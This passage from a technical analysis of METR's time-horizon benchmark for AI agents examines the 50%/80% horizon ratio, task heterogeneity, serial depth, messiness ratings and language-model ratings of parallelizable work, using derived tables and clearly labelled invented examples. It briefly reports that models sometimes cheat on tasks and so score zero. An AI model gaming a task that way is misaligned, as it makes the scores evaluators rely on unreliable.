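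Variation among tasks of equal length can account for it, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but half of the tasks have a longer half-life than the other half. At short lengths, most failures come from the harder half. At long lengths, the agent has failed nearly all of the harder tasks, and the surviving successes come from the easier half, which fail slowly. The combined curve starts to fall early and then stretches out. The ratio grows with the gap between the two half-lives (all derived):

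| Half-life on easier tasks, compared with harder ones | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Equal | 3.1 |
| 4 times as long | 3.5 |
| 9 times as long | 4.0 |
| 16 times as long | 4.5 |
| 64 times as long | 6.2 |

The ninefold case matches the difference that the 90% check made to the half-life, so a suite in which half the tasks allow such checks and half allow none would already give a ratio at the bottom of METR's range. Two groups of tasks need an extreme gap in failure rates to reach the top of the range, but a continuous spread of failure rates reaches it more naturally. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint written with heavy use of AI assistants, applies a classical theorem to show that any METR-style curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. A slope of 1 corresponds to a ratio of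 four, and lower slopes give higher ratios, so METR's whole four-to-six range qualifies.

The unanimous runs and GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks of similar length both suggest that such variation is large. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates it with a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, then computes two versions of the 80% horizon. The typical version uses a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal version uses a randomly chosen task of that length, which may be unusually hard or easy. The two versions agree at 50% success, but at 80% the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, while METR's published figure was 42 minutes.

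Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry of METR disputed the size of this effect in the comments on the post. Kwa argued that METR's curve is already close to the marginal version, because the fit includes every task of a given length, easy or hard. Barry, whose model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents, suspected that Moss had counted noise in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If Barry is right, the true spread in difficulty is smaller. But noise in the time estimates would still flatten METR's curve and widen the ratio, so it is a second explanation for the gap.

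A third explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with an extra parameter, κ, that lets the failure rate change with time. The rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls if κ is below 1. He estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. Ratios of four to six correspond to κ between 0.82 and 0.63 (derived), so his estimates for the models fit the gap well. Because of Hamilton's result, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

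But the curve doesn't show how the failure rate changes within any one task. Zhao proves that a falling curve is compatible with a rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, as long as the tasks differ in the right way. Only repeated runs of the same task can help tell these cases apart. If each task has a constant rate, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task with the same rate, because both require two hours of work without a failure. This also holds for a mixture of tasks if the mixture is the same at both lengths.

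Zhao tested this on METR's public records of individual runs. On the 2025 suite, GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as in one run of a 1.2-hour task (a length derived from the estimated shift). For the five strongest agents on that suite, the equivalent lengths ranged from 1.2 to 1.4 hours, and every confidence interval stayed below two hours. The result held when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. It contradicts both a falling and a constant failure rate. Repeated runs agree more than either allows, so the tasks must differ from each other even more than a mixture of constant rates requires.

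Zhao can't tell which of the two remaining explanations is right. Failure rates may really rise within a task, as they did in the example of the growing history. Or human time may be a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent, with difficulty growing faster than time on any given task. Telling them apart would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths. The evidence is also weaker on METR's current suite. With all tasks included, nine of the ten strongest agents had intervals below two hours, but none did when only tasks that people had completed under the clock were included.

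The ratio has changed with the method and the suite. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR revised the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2026 from 59 and 15 minutes to about 55 and 20, using the same suite. That lowers the ratio from about four to 2.8, below Ord's prediction. Zhao's fitted slopes imply that the ratio for GPT-5 rose from 3.5 on the 2025 suite to 5.7 on the current one, and that it is 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (derived). Because the ratio depends this much on how METR fits its curve, it can't establish how agents fail.

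Variation among tasks of equal length is the best-supported explanation for the gap, because it also explains the unanimous runs. Depth may cause some of that variation, but missing feedback, unfamiliar tools or an unusual programming language would widen the ratio in the same way.

### What a horizon means for a mixed set of tasks

If an agent does better on wide tasks than on deep ones, a single horizon averages two different abilities. Suppose the agent's success on each kind follows METR's formula, with its own horizon. METR gives the average slope on its suite as roughly 0.6 per doubling, meaning that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.6. In the formula from the first section, that is β = 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87. If a share w of the tasks is wide, the pooled success rate at human time t is

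P(t) = w·σ(0.6·log₂(H_wide/t)) + (1 − w)·σ(0.6·log₂(H_deep/t))

and the pooled 50% horizon is the t at which P(t) = 0.5.

As an illustration, let the horizon be 16 hours on wide tasks and 1 hour on deep ones, with equal numbers of each. The two curves then balance at the geometric mean, √(16 × 1) = 4 hours. A four-hour task is two doublings below the wide horizon, so the log-odds are +1.2 and the agent succeeds on 77% of wide tasks. It is two doublings above the deep horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the agent succeeds on 23% of deep tasks. The average is exactly 50%. For other shares the crossing moves, although the agent is the same:

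| Share of wide tasks | Pooled 50% horizon | Success on wide tasks at that length | Success on deep tasks at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 h | (none in the set) | 50% |
| 20% | 1 h 34 min | 88% | 40% |
| 50% | 4 h | 77% | 23% |
| 80% | 10 h 14 min | 60% | 12% |
| 100% | 16 h | 50% | (none in the set) |

These numbers are illustrative. An agent with a ten-hour benchmark horizon would fail seven times out of eight on a ten-hour chain of dependent work. On an even mix of work, the same agent's horizon would be four hours. A benchmark horizon applies to a job only if the job has roughly the same mix of work as the benchmark, or if the mix doesn't matter.

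Mixing also flattens the pooled curve. In the even mix, the slope at the four-hour crossing is about 0.43 per doubling instead of 0.6, and the 80% horizon is about 30 minutes, an eighth of the 50% horizon. Within each kind of task, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. A low slope could therefore be a sign that a suite combines tasks on which the agent has very different horizons.

In the extended formula with the depth coefficient γ, the horizon on tasks of width W is W^(−γ/β) times the horizon on pure chains. With γ = −0.5β, the invented value from the first section, a sixteenfold gap between the two horizons would require tasks of width 256. If only serial depth mattered, a width of 16 would be enough. METR's rule against tasks that people can trivially split probably keeps most tasks that wide out of its suite, so the real effect there is likely to be smaller (conjecture). Still,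 when METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it reported that the trend in horizons was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

### Leaving depth out of the fit

The extended formula adds the serial depth D of a task to METR's fit:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t) + γ log(D/t)

When γ is zero, the formula matches the model in which agents never catch their errors. When γ = −β, the terms in t cancel and the formula becomes β(log h − log D), so success depends only on serial depth, and human time predicts it only because deep tasks tend to be long. The earlier example, with 90% success on 100 checkable repairs and 37% on 100 uncheckable deductions, gives γ = −0.59, which is about two-thirds of the way from zero to −β when β is 0.87 (illustration). So γ largely measures how much better agents recover from errors when the work is wide.

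METR's fit leaves out the second term. Suppose that the share of the work on the longest chain changes with task length, so that on average

log(D/t) = a + b log t

Substituting this into the extended formula gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = (β log h + γa) − (β − γb) log t

A fit that uses only human time therefore estimates the slope as β − γb instead of β. This is omitted-variable bias, because the coefficient on time includes the part of depth's effect that correlates with time. When γ is negative, the direction of the bias depends on the sign of b.

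In an example with invented values, β = 0.87, γ = −0.435, and a sixteenfold increase in length changes the depth share by a factor of two.

| How depth changes with length | b | Fitted slope | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks are wider | −0.25 | 0.76 | 6.2 |
| No relation | 0 | 0.87 | 4.9 |
| Long tasks are deeper | +0.25 | 0.98 | 4.1 |

A modest trend in depth, in either direction, would be enough to move the ratio across METR's whole reported range. Both directions are plausible, because METR's single-step items tend to make its longer tasks look wider by comparison, while copying and scripting have the opposite effect if they shorten the time labels of repetitive wide tasks and leave the deep ones at the top of the range.

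The substitution is exact only if depth follows the trend line perfectly. Tasks scatter around it, and in a logistic fit this scatter flattens the curve even if depth has no relation to length. In the even mix, for example, the share of wide tasks was the same at every length, and the slope still fell from 0.6 to 0.43. Changes in the mix with length also undermine Zhao's test with repeated runs. In two toy calculations where the mix changed with length, a true shift of 0.5 came out as 0.70 and 0.32. Zhao discusses task composition in general terms and doesn't discuss depth.

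The slope also varies along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and roughly straight elsewhere, so an agent's horizon can go from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it takes to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the extended formula, difficulty stays flat if β − γb = 0. If only depth matters, this happens when b = −1, meaning tasks get longer without getting deeper. Nobody has checked whether METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are like that. Another possible explanation is that people spend part of their time on short tasks reading instructions, which adds little difficulty for an agent.

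Measuring D for every task and including it in the fit would remove the bias, but only if depth and length don't vary together too closely. If every long task in a suite were wide and every short one deep, the regression couldn't separate the effects of length and shape. If the correlation between log t and log(D/t) were 0.9, the standard error of γ would be about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation (derived). METR's 66 single-step items don't help to estimate γ directly, because log(D/t) is zero for all of them. Estimating γ requires tasks that take people the same time but differ in depth, like the invented list of faults and chain of deductions.

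## Ratings of task messiness

Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness, meaning the untidy features of real work that benchmarks usually leave out, but not for serial depth. They got the idea from reading failed runs. Two of the tasks that agents found hardest for their length require the agent to guess a hidden function, with a penalty for each probe. In another task, a local file documented a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. To test whether such features make tasks harder than human time predicts, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors and rated each task on all of them.

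### The 16 factors

The last column below sorts the factors by structure, which METR did not do. It uses the terms defined earlier, plus feedback, meaning how soon the agent learns that it has made an error.

| Factor | A task has it if | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | it represents or comes from a real job that nobody has simplified into a smaller one | none |
| Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something the agent can't replenish | coupling |
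| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily get back to the starting state | coupling |
| Irreversible mistakes | an early error could permanently lower the best possible score | coupling |
| Changing environment | conditions that matter change even if the agent does nothing | required state |
| Difficult counterfactuals | the agent struggles to tell its own effects from other causes | feedback |
| Scoring not purely automatic | a person has to judge some of the result | none |
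| Implicit requirements | a useless result could meet the stated conditions, and the scoring checks for this | required state |
| Unclear scoring | missing details about the scoring make the best course of action uncertain | required state |
| Exploited weaknesses | an opponent takes advantage of poor play | none |
| No way to check | the task offers no check on an answer during the run, and building one takes real work | feedback |
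| Real-time coordination | the agent must work live with other agents or services, or manage several processes at once | width |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change its own code or build itself a tool | none |
| Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | none |
| Information seeking | the agent needs information that it couldn't know in advance | required state |
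| Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | none |

Some definitions are quite precise. A task has the irreversible mistakes factor if the rater judges that someone at the 20th percentile of people who know the field but not the task would have more than a 20% chance of making a permanent, score-lowering mistake in the first half of their working time. A task has the limited resource factor if managing some resource, such as a fixed number of guesses, matters more to the result than managing the usual limits on time and computing cost.

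None of the factors measures serial depth. The list of 96 faults and the chain of 96 deductions would get the same messiness score if they came with the same instructions, tools and scoring. The closest factor is real-time coordination, but it is closer to a measure of width. A task gets the point if it requires several training runs in parallel, but not if it only requires watching one, so a wide task can be rated messier than a deep one.

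Several factors do measure coupling, as a change to the supplier tool shows. Suppose the suppliers' servers accept only ten test requests in total. The seven importers still don't need each other's results, so the serial depth is still two hours. But a programmer who uses eight requests on the first supplier has two left for the other six. The task now has a limited resource, and it is probably also hard to reset and open to irreversible mistakes, since nobody can get the requests back. This one change adds as many as three points, so the sum gives some features much more weight than others.

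### How METR rated the tasks

Two internal contractors and one researcher labeled the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They marked each of 16 factors as present or absent, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The single-step SWAA items have no ratings.

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

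An average of 3.2 means that each factor is present in a fifth of the tasks on average, but some factors are much more common than others. According to the paper's list of limitations, every task is scored automatically, none involves other autonomous agents, and few HCAST tasks limit a resource in a way that matters. Very few penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. The factors closest to coupling are therefore rare in the suite, and any effect of the total score probably comes mostly from the other factors.

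### The effect at equal human time

To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues used the excess success rate, which is the agent's observed success rate on a task minus the rate its fitted curve predicts from human time. This is the residual as defined here. For example, o3's fitted curve predicts 64% success on a 56-minute task, so if o3 succeeded on 50% of its runs, the excess would be −14 percentage points.

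The messiness analysis uses the plain difference, but elsewhere in the paper the same term means that difference divided by the predicted rate. Under the second definition, a 14-point shortfall would be −22% on the 56-minute task but −64% on an eight-hour task, where the predicted rate is only 22%.

On the HCAST tasks, each extra messiness point lowered the excess success rate by 8.1 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that human time leaves unexplained (R² = 0.25). The paper gives no confidence interval for the 8.1 points. A range derived from the R², assuming equal weights, is about 5 to 11 points if the 97 tasks are independent and about 4 to 12 if each of the 46 task families counts as a single observation.

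One extra point of messiness hurts an agent about as much as making the task take humans 1.5 times longer (derived). At 50% success, a loss of 8.1 percentage points lowers the log-odds by about 0.33, and METR's average slope is a drop of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of human time.

The straight line can't hold for very messy tasks. From the average messiness score of 3.2, it predicts a loss of 47 percentage points at a score of 9 and 96 points at a score of 15. An agent that succeeds half the time at the average score would then have a success rate far below zero at 15. The team describes the line as a rough approximation for expressing the size of the effect.

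Other evidence suggests that something besides human time makes some tasks hard for every agent. Excess success rates, divided by the predicted rates, have an average correlation of 0.38 between agents. The correlation would be close to zero if human time captured everything the agents had in common.

### Why the 8.1 points could be too low or too high

Longer tasks tend to be messier, and the suite has very few short tasks with high messiness scores. METR first fitted success to human time alone and then compared the residuals with messiness, so some of the effect of messiness was attributed to time in the first step. In a linear model, the second step recovers only 1 − r² of the true effect, where r is the correlation between messiness and the logarithm of human time. If r were 0.5, a measured effect of 8.1 points would mean a true effect of 10.8 points (derived, with an assumed r).

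Because of the same overlap, leaving out messiness makes the fitted slope on human time too steep, just as leaving out depth can. If messiness rose by half a point with each doubling of length (an invented figure), it would account for about 0.16 of the 0.6 log-odds an agent loses per doubling, or roughly a quarter.

If METR's straight line passes through the middle of the flat stretch of the curve that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, it predicts too much success on the shorter tasks in that stretch and too little on the longer ones. The longer tasks tend to be messier, so their better-than-predicted results would make the effect of messiness look smaller than it is.

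Disagreement among raters has the same effect. On the podcast AXRP, David Rein called subjectivity the biggest challenge for measures of this kind, because people have very different ideas of what is messy. The paper reports no measure of agreement for the messiness labels, but it does for grades of agents' solutions to issues in METR's own repository, where the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91% and the contractors' at 50–60%. If the messiness scores had a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of their variation was real, the true effect would be about 13.5 points (derived).

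Errors in human times have the opposite effect. Messy tasks take people longer, and noisy time labels only partly account for that, so the messiness score picks up some of the effect of length. A single label can also shift a residual by about as much as one messiness point does. METR lists the easy version of the HCAST contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so the curve for o3 predicts 12% success on the easy version and 19% on the hard one. An agent that did equally well on both would have residuals seven percentage points apart because of the labels alone (derived).

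The way METR chose the factors is a more serious reason to expect exaggeration. The team picked 16 properties that they expected to matter to agents, all of which should make a task harder. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this selects against the models of the time to some extent, so the correlation may be stronger than it should be. They had also formed their suspicions by reading failures on tasks in the same suite, including the two hidden-function tasks, whose missing feedback and costly probes match several of the factors. A fair test would apply the list to new tasks that had no influence on it.

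They expect an adjustment for messiness to work less well for models released long before or after the analysis. Newer agents could have lost some of the weaknesses that the factors capture. No published regression appears to repeat the analysis with agents from 2026.

Finally, the sum doesn't show which factors matter. A task drawn from real life with implicit requirements and a novel constraint scores 3, the same as a task with limited guesses, no way to reset and irreversible mistakes, though the second is much more tightly coupled. The paper gives no separate effects for the factors, and estimating 16 effects from 97 related tasks would be difficult, especially for factors that almost no task has.

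### An experiment with scrambled file names

METR also made one task messier. In the original, the worker searches a set of folders for a fact in a document identified in the instructions as the AR report. In the changed version, the document is not named in the instructions, the folders have random numbers for names, and the files have names like "final". METR ran o1 about a hundred times across the two versions and timed people on both.

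| Version | o1's success rate | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled | 50% | 53 minutes |

People took more than twice as long on the modified version as on the original, but o1 did better on it. In the original, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file uses the name "ARA report", and then guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly and found the right document more often.

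METR's formula predicts that o1's success rate would fall from 34% to about 21% as the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes (derived, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling). It rose to 50% instead. The 16-point rise could be luck, since its margin of error is about 19 points with 50 runs per version. But 50% is well above 21%, so the longer human time was a poor guide to how the difficulty changed for o1.

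This experiment doesn't test the 16 factors, because both versions require the worker to look for information and the scrambled names don't seem to add another factor. But it shows that people and agents can respond differently to the same kind of untidiness. Kwa and colleagues call it one limited example of how hard it is to predict the effect of a task's features.

### The trend in messier and cleaner tasks

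The paper's main defense of its forecasts is that agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The team found no evidence that progress on the messier tasks had plateaued or was much slower, and forecasters can use this result to argue that the trend will carry over to real work.

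If success rises by the same number of percentage points on the cleaner and messier halves of the tasks, the horizon may still have grown faster on either half. As an invented example, suppose success rose from 40% to 80% on the cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the horizon doubled 3.0 times on the cleaner tasks and 3.7 times on the messier ones. If the cleaner tasks had instead gone from 55% to 95%, their horizon would have doubled 4.6 times.

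Witkin argues from the same split that the headline result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, since METR regards messier tasks as more like real ones. But the messier half also has longer tasks, which agents would fail more often even if messiness made no difference. If the 30% covers the same agents as the 40-point rise on short tasks, the best of them succeeded on at least 40% of the short messy tasks, and the longer ones brought the average down. A horizon fitted to the messier half alone would be a fairer headline than its raw success rate.

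Witkin's complaint about realism is harder to answer, because even the messier half of the tasks is fairly clean. The overall average is 3.2, so the messier half could average 6.4 (derived) at most, and only if the cleaner half averaged zero. The real figure is almost certainly lower. Neither half comes near the 9 to 15 points of a research paper, so the similar trends in the two halves are weak evidence about work of that kind.

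Thomas Kwa has since written that METR did the minimum work needed for a robust main result, which left too little data for some secondary and subset analyses. He doesn't mention the messiness split, but dividing 104 tasks by both messiness and length leaves small groups.

### Whether automatically scored tasks can be messy

Rein described a colleague at METR who would call none of the tasks messy, because an algorithm scores them all and the instructions tell the worker what to do. Rein said on AXRP that much of the difficulty in real work is deciding what needs doing. By that standard, tasks rated 3 and tasks rated 7 are both clean. The paper acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments.

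METR's evidence that both halves improved at a similar rate can't settle this objection, because both consist of automatically scored tasks. Progress on such tasks could also be faster than on others, because AI developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks and can use any task that a program can grade. Kwa argues that a benchmark will therefore overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard to achieve. He lists the difference between messy and non-messy tasks among the ways METR's benchmark differs from the real world.

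Rein didn't choose when asked whether messiness or human time would be the better predictor if he could have only one. He said METR was looking for other task properties that explain success, and guessed that it would keep using time horizons with multipliers for such factors.

### Work since the 2025 ratings

No published messiness scores appear to cover the tasks that METR added in January 2026. A language model has since rated METR's tasks on a different list of factors, including parallel work and handoffs. In its March 2026 note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) still listed messiness among the ways tasks vary, and warned that the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. METR estimates that the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in each direction.

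Other researchers have added single messy properties to tasks in a controlled way, which avoids having to score existing tasks by judgment. *LHAW* (2026) starts with tasks that agents can already do when the instructions are complete, including code repairs from real software projects and office work in a simulated company. It then removes information that matters, leaving the agent to work out, for example, which dataset "the latest dataset" is. The team ran trials to see what each removal did, and classed 100 variants of code-repair and tool-use tasks as critical to the outcome (31), divergent (34) or benign (35). A rater might have marked all 100 as underspecified, but by this test the missing information was harmless in about a third of them.

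*AM-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea more systematically. It writes six underspecified versions of each of 48 existing tasks, 288 in total, and each version mainly removes one kind of information. Comparing an agent's runs on a version with its runs on the complete task holds the rest of the work fixed, so the difference can't come from messier tasks also being longer from the start. The design also separates the effects of different kinds of missing information, which METR's sum can't do.

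*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) builds changing conditions into office-style work on a desktop computer. Emails or chat messages can arrive while the agent is working and impose new constraints, and the agent has to notice them and revise its earlier decisions. METR's static tasks rarely have this kind of coupling, in which a late message can invalidate finished work. A simulated user can also supply evidence missing from the files or resolve conflicting records.

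These benchmarks change what a worker knows and when they learn it. Removing a sentence from the instructions raises the required state, but it doesn't by itself make independent steps depend on one another. The agent may first have to ask a question or search for a file, which adds a step or two, but the seven importers remain independent of one another.

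## Ratings and tests of decomposability, parallel work and handoffs

METR's messiness score is a poor guide to whether several people could share a task, or whether one person could hand it to another halfway through. In 2026 an analyst using METR's task data had a language model rate the tasks on both. The ratings explained almost nothing about which tasks agents find unusually hard, but the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of serial depth. In older experiments, people shared programming work or handed it over, but those experiments did not use METR's tasks.

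### How GPT-5.4 rated the tasks

The analyst wanted to know why agents are far stronger on some kinds of task than others. A popular explanation, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. To test this and several competing explanations, the analyst placed GPT-5.4 inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* on 5 March 2026, so the ratings are newer than METR's enlarged January suite. The analyst left out METR's shortest tasks because recent agents nearly always complete them.

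GPT-5.4 had the same tools as an agent attempting the task, so it could read the instructions, explore the files, run commands and inspect any scoring code it found. For each factor it gave a score, a confidence from 1 to 10, a short explanation with evidence, and any reason for doubt. The list has 20 yes-or-no factors, three factors on numerical scales, and six composites built from the others. Most concern feedback, such as whether the agent can check its own score with little effort, or novelty, such as whether known methods are enough. Four concern the structure of the work.

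| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| Short subtasks | Yes if the task splits into subtasks and the longest takes an expert less than 5% of the time for the whole |
| Parallelizable | Yes if a team of experts could finish in less than 10% of the time one expert needs |
| Easy handoffs | Yes if experts could complete a task of X hours by taking turns, each with only X/10 hours |
| Team time | The percentage of one expert's time that a team would need, from 1 to 100 |

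The tasks invented earlier show what each rating picks up. These are the answers a careful rater should give, not GPT-5.4's.

| Task | Short subtasks | Parallelizable | Easy handoffs | Team time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 separate faults | yes | yes | yes | 1% |
| Supplier tool | no | no | probably | 25% |
| Chain of 96 deductions | yes | no | depends on what the next person must know | 100% |
| Long trail of files in an archive | yes | no | yes | 100% |

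A task made up of short subtasks is not necessarily wide. The faults and the deductions both consist of five-minute pieces, about 1% of an eight-hour task, so both get a yes on the test for short subtasks. How easily a task can be handed off depends on how much state must be passed on, not on its depth, so the archive trail gets a yes on handoffs even though it is completely serial.

The parallelizable rating tracks depth only coarsely. The supplier tool and the chain of deductions are both rated "no", even though a team of seven can finish the supplier tool in a quarter of the time one person needs. Only the team-time percentage separates the supplier tool from both extremes.

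### Comparing the ratings with agents' results

For each task and model, the analyst computed a gap, which is the residual with its sign flipped. A positive gap means the task is harder for agents than its length suggests. The analyst then averaged each task's gap across GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Averaging over models reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it can't remove an error in the human time, because all four predictions use the same time. If METR lists a four-hour task at eight hours, all four models will seem to do better on it than expected for its length.

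The analyst used three measures of how well a yes-or-no factor predicts the averaged gap. The first was the correlation between the two, and the second was the difference in average gap between tasks with and without the factor. The third was how well the factor predicted whether a task was harder or easier than expected, using only tasks whose gap was not close to zero.

Before running the full analysis, the analyst tried out the factors, the grading prompt and the measures on a small subset of tasks and registered three factors as the most promising. Testing 26 factors with no real effect would produce 1.3 false positives on average at the 5% level (derived). The analyst therefore also computed wider intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and would give a threshold of about 0.2% for 26 tests.

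The three promising factors had small effects and wide intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Among a wider set that the analyst had registered as interesting, the only significant result in the expected direction was for tasks that an agent can solve by combining approaches it already knows, and it was barely significant, on only one of the three measures. Few factors would have been significant even without the correction. The analyst called the exercise mostly a null result and did not single out any structural factor as an exception.

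The analyst still believes that agents' abilities are very uneven, and blames the method and the data for the missing signal. The experience moved the analyst moderately toward thinking that no simple, objectively measurable property of tasks explains the unevenness. From reading transcripts, the analyst guesses that agents do better on tasks that are close to their training or that let them raise their score in small steps. Neither property is a form of width, although wide tasks often allow small steps. For example, an agent fixing 96 separate faults can watch the number of remaining faults fall.

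### What the analysis could have missed

The number of tasks limits how weak a correlation any such test can detect. If METR's current suite of 228 tasks still includes the original 66 single-step items, excluding them would leave about 160. Many of those belong to families of similar tasks, which give less information than independent ones. The table gives the smallest true correlation that a test would detect four times in five (derived).

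| Independent observations | One factor tested alone | 26 factors, with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The messiness score of Kwa and colleagues explained a quarter of the variation in their residuals, a correlation of 0.5. The score is the sum of 16 factors. If those factors were independent and mattered equally, each would have a correlation of 0.5/√16, or about 0.13, with the residuals. A test of single factors would have missed correlations that small, so the near-null result of 2026 doesn't contradict the messiness result of 2025.

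Yes-or-no labels lose more information when one answer is rare. METR excludes tasks that people can trivially split, so few tasks are likely to meet the 10% threshold for parallel work. If 8 of 160 tasks met it, and width were normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a true correlation of 0.4 with agents' results, the yes-or-no label would have a correlation of only 0.19 (derived). The analyst also suspected that numerical ratings might have shown more.

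Suppose also that the gaps between actual and predicted success have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 8 tasks in one group and 152 in the other, the difference between the groups' averages has a 95% interval of about 21 points in either direction, so a 20-point advantage for wide tasks would be hard to distinguish from no advantage. The hypothetical agent with a 16-hour horizon on wide work and a one-hour horizon on deep work did 54 points better on wide four-hour tasks than on deep ones. An effect that large should be detectable even with eight tasks, if the labels are right.

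The labels may often be wrong. The analyst spot-checked some of them and found them reasonable, but called the checking quite limited because some definitions are vague and judging the labels takes detailed knowledge of the task. GPT-5.4 also rated the tasks without reference solutions. The instructions show that the supplier tool has seven importers, but not that fixing one bug will expose a second that depends on it, because someone has to fix the first bug to find that out. Depth is therefore probably harder to rate than a factor like whether a task has a scoring script (conjecture).

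GPT-5.4 rated each task's structure in the same session as it rated how much harder the task is for AI systems than for people. If it rates a task as hard for agents, it might also rate the task as more serial than it is. It might instead rate a task as less serial than it is if it treats any job with many parts as easy to share. Collecting the structural and difficulty ratings in separate sessions would prevent this.

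The choice of agents also reduces the information in the data. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so with METR's average slope its predicted success on a 15-minute task is about 97% (derived). It can beat that prediction by at most three points, however wide the task is, so most of the evidence on width has to come from long tasks. METR has measured human times for few of those. Cheating also adds noise, because a run in which a model cheats scores zero even if the model could have solved the task honestly.

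Like the regression on messiness, the analysis fits human time first, so it understates the effect of depth if long tasks are usually deeper. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithm of human time and the depth rating would reduce the estimated effect by a quarter, and one of 0.9 would reduce it by about four-fifths (derived).

None of the six composite factors includes a structural property, so the analysis could not detect an effect that depends on both structure and another property. We might expect such an effect because an agent that can check every step can retry failed steps as easily in a chain as in a list, so depth should hurt most on tasks without checks. A test would compare deep and wide tasks separately for tasks with easy checks and tasks without. With 160 tasks, some of the four groups would be very small.

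METR's suite also covers a narrow range of work. *How to game the METR plot* reports that, judging by their descriptions, the HCAST tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. It counts only 14 tasks in that range of METR's chart. If the contests tend to require a chain of discoveries and the machine-learning tasks tend to allow parallel experiments, a rating of depth in this range partly reflects the subject, and companies may have trained their models more on one subject than the other (conjecture).

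Coupling probably varies even less than subject matter, because METR's tasks involve no other agents. Witkin quotes a passage from METR's paper saying that coordinating or competing with others would likely make tasks harder. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks, and that goals can change along the way. A suite of self-contained tasks can't show how much such connections matter.

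### Putting team time into METR's formula

The most useful of GPT-5.4's ratings for the question of serial depth is the team-time percentage. If a team is large enough and loses no time to coordination, it finishes in the time of the longest chain, so its time divided by one expert's time is D/t. That is the ratio in the extended formula, which becomes

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t) + γ log(R/100)

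where R is the team-time percentage. In METR's regression, log(R/100) would simply be a second predictor.

The table uses an invented value of γ, −0.435, which is half the size of a typical slope. It also uses a task length at which the agent succeeds on half of all pure chains.

| Task | R | log(R/100) | Change in log-odds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of deductions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
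| Supplier tool | 25 | −1.39 | +0.60 | 65% |
| 96 separate faults | 1 | −4.61 | +2.00 | 88% |

GPT-5.4's prompt did not specify a team size, and R depends on it. The supplier tool takes four people three hours (R = 37.5) or seven people two hours (R = 25). A rater who imagines four people can never go below 25, even for the 96 faults. Time spent on coordination also raises R. R/100 is therefore more likely to overestimate D/t than to underestimate it, especially for very wide tasks. Telling the rater to assume "as many experts as are useful, with no time lost to coordination" would bring the rating closer to the definition of serial depth.

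Asking raters directly what percentage of the time a team would need avoids a bias that comes from asking for the depth in hours. With a depth in hours, the analyst must divide by METR's human time, and errors in that time bias γ downward. Errors in the percentage itself still push the estimate of γ toward zero. If only half of the variation in log(R/100) is real and the errors are unrelated to length, the estimate is about half the true γ (derived).

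The regression should estimate γ and β together, which avoids the two-step problem with residuals. It could use one γ for all agents and a separate h and β for each. METR gives tasks different weights in its fit, and the new regression would need the same weights to produce comparable horizons. It would also need a separate difficulty parameter for each task, as in Moss's model, because when several agents each fail the same task six times, the failures are closer to one observation about that task's shape than to dozens.

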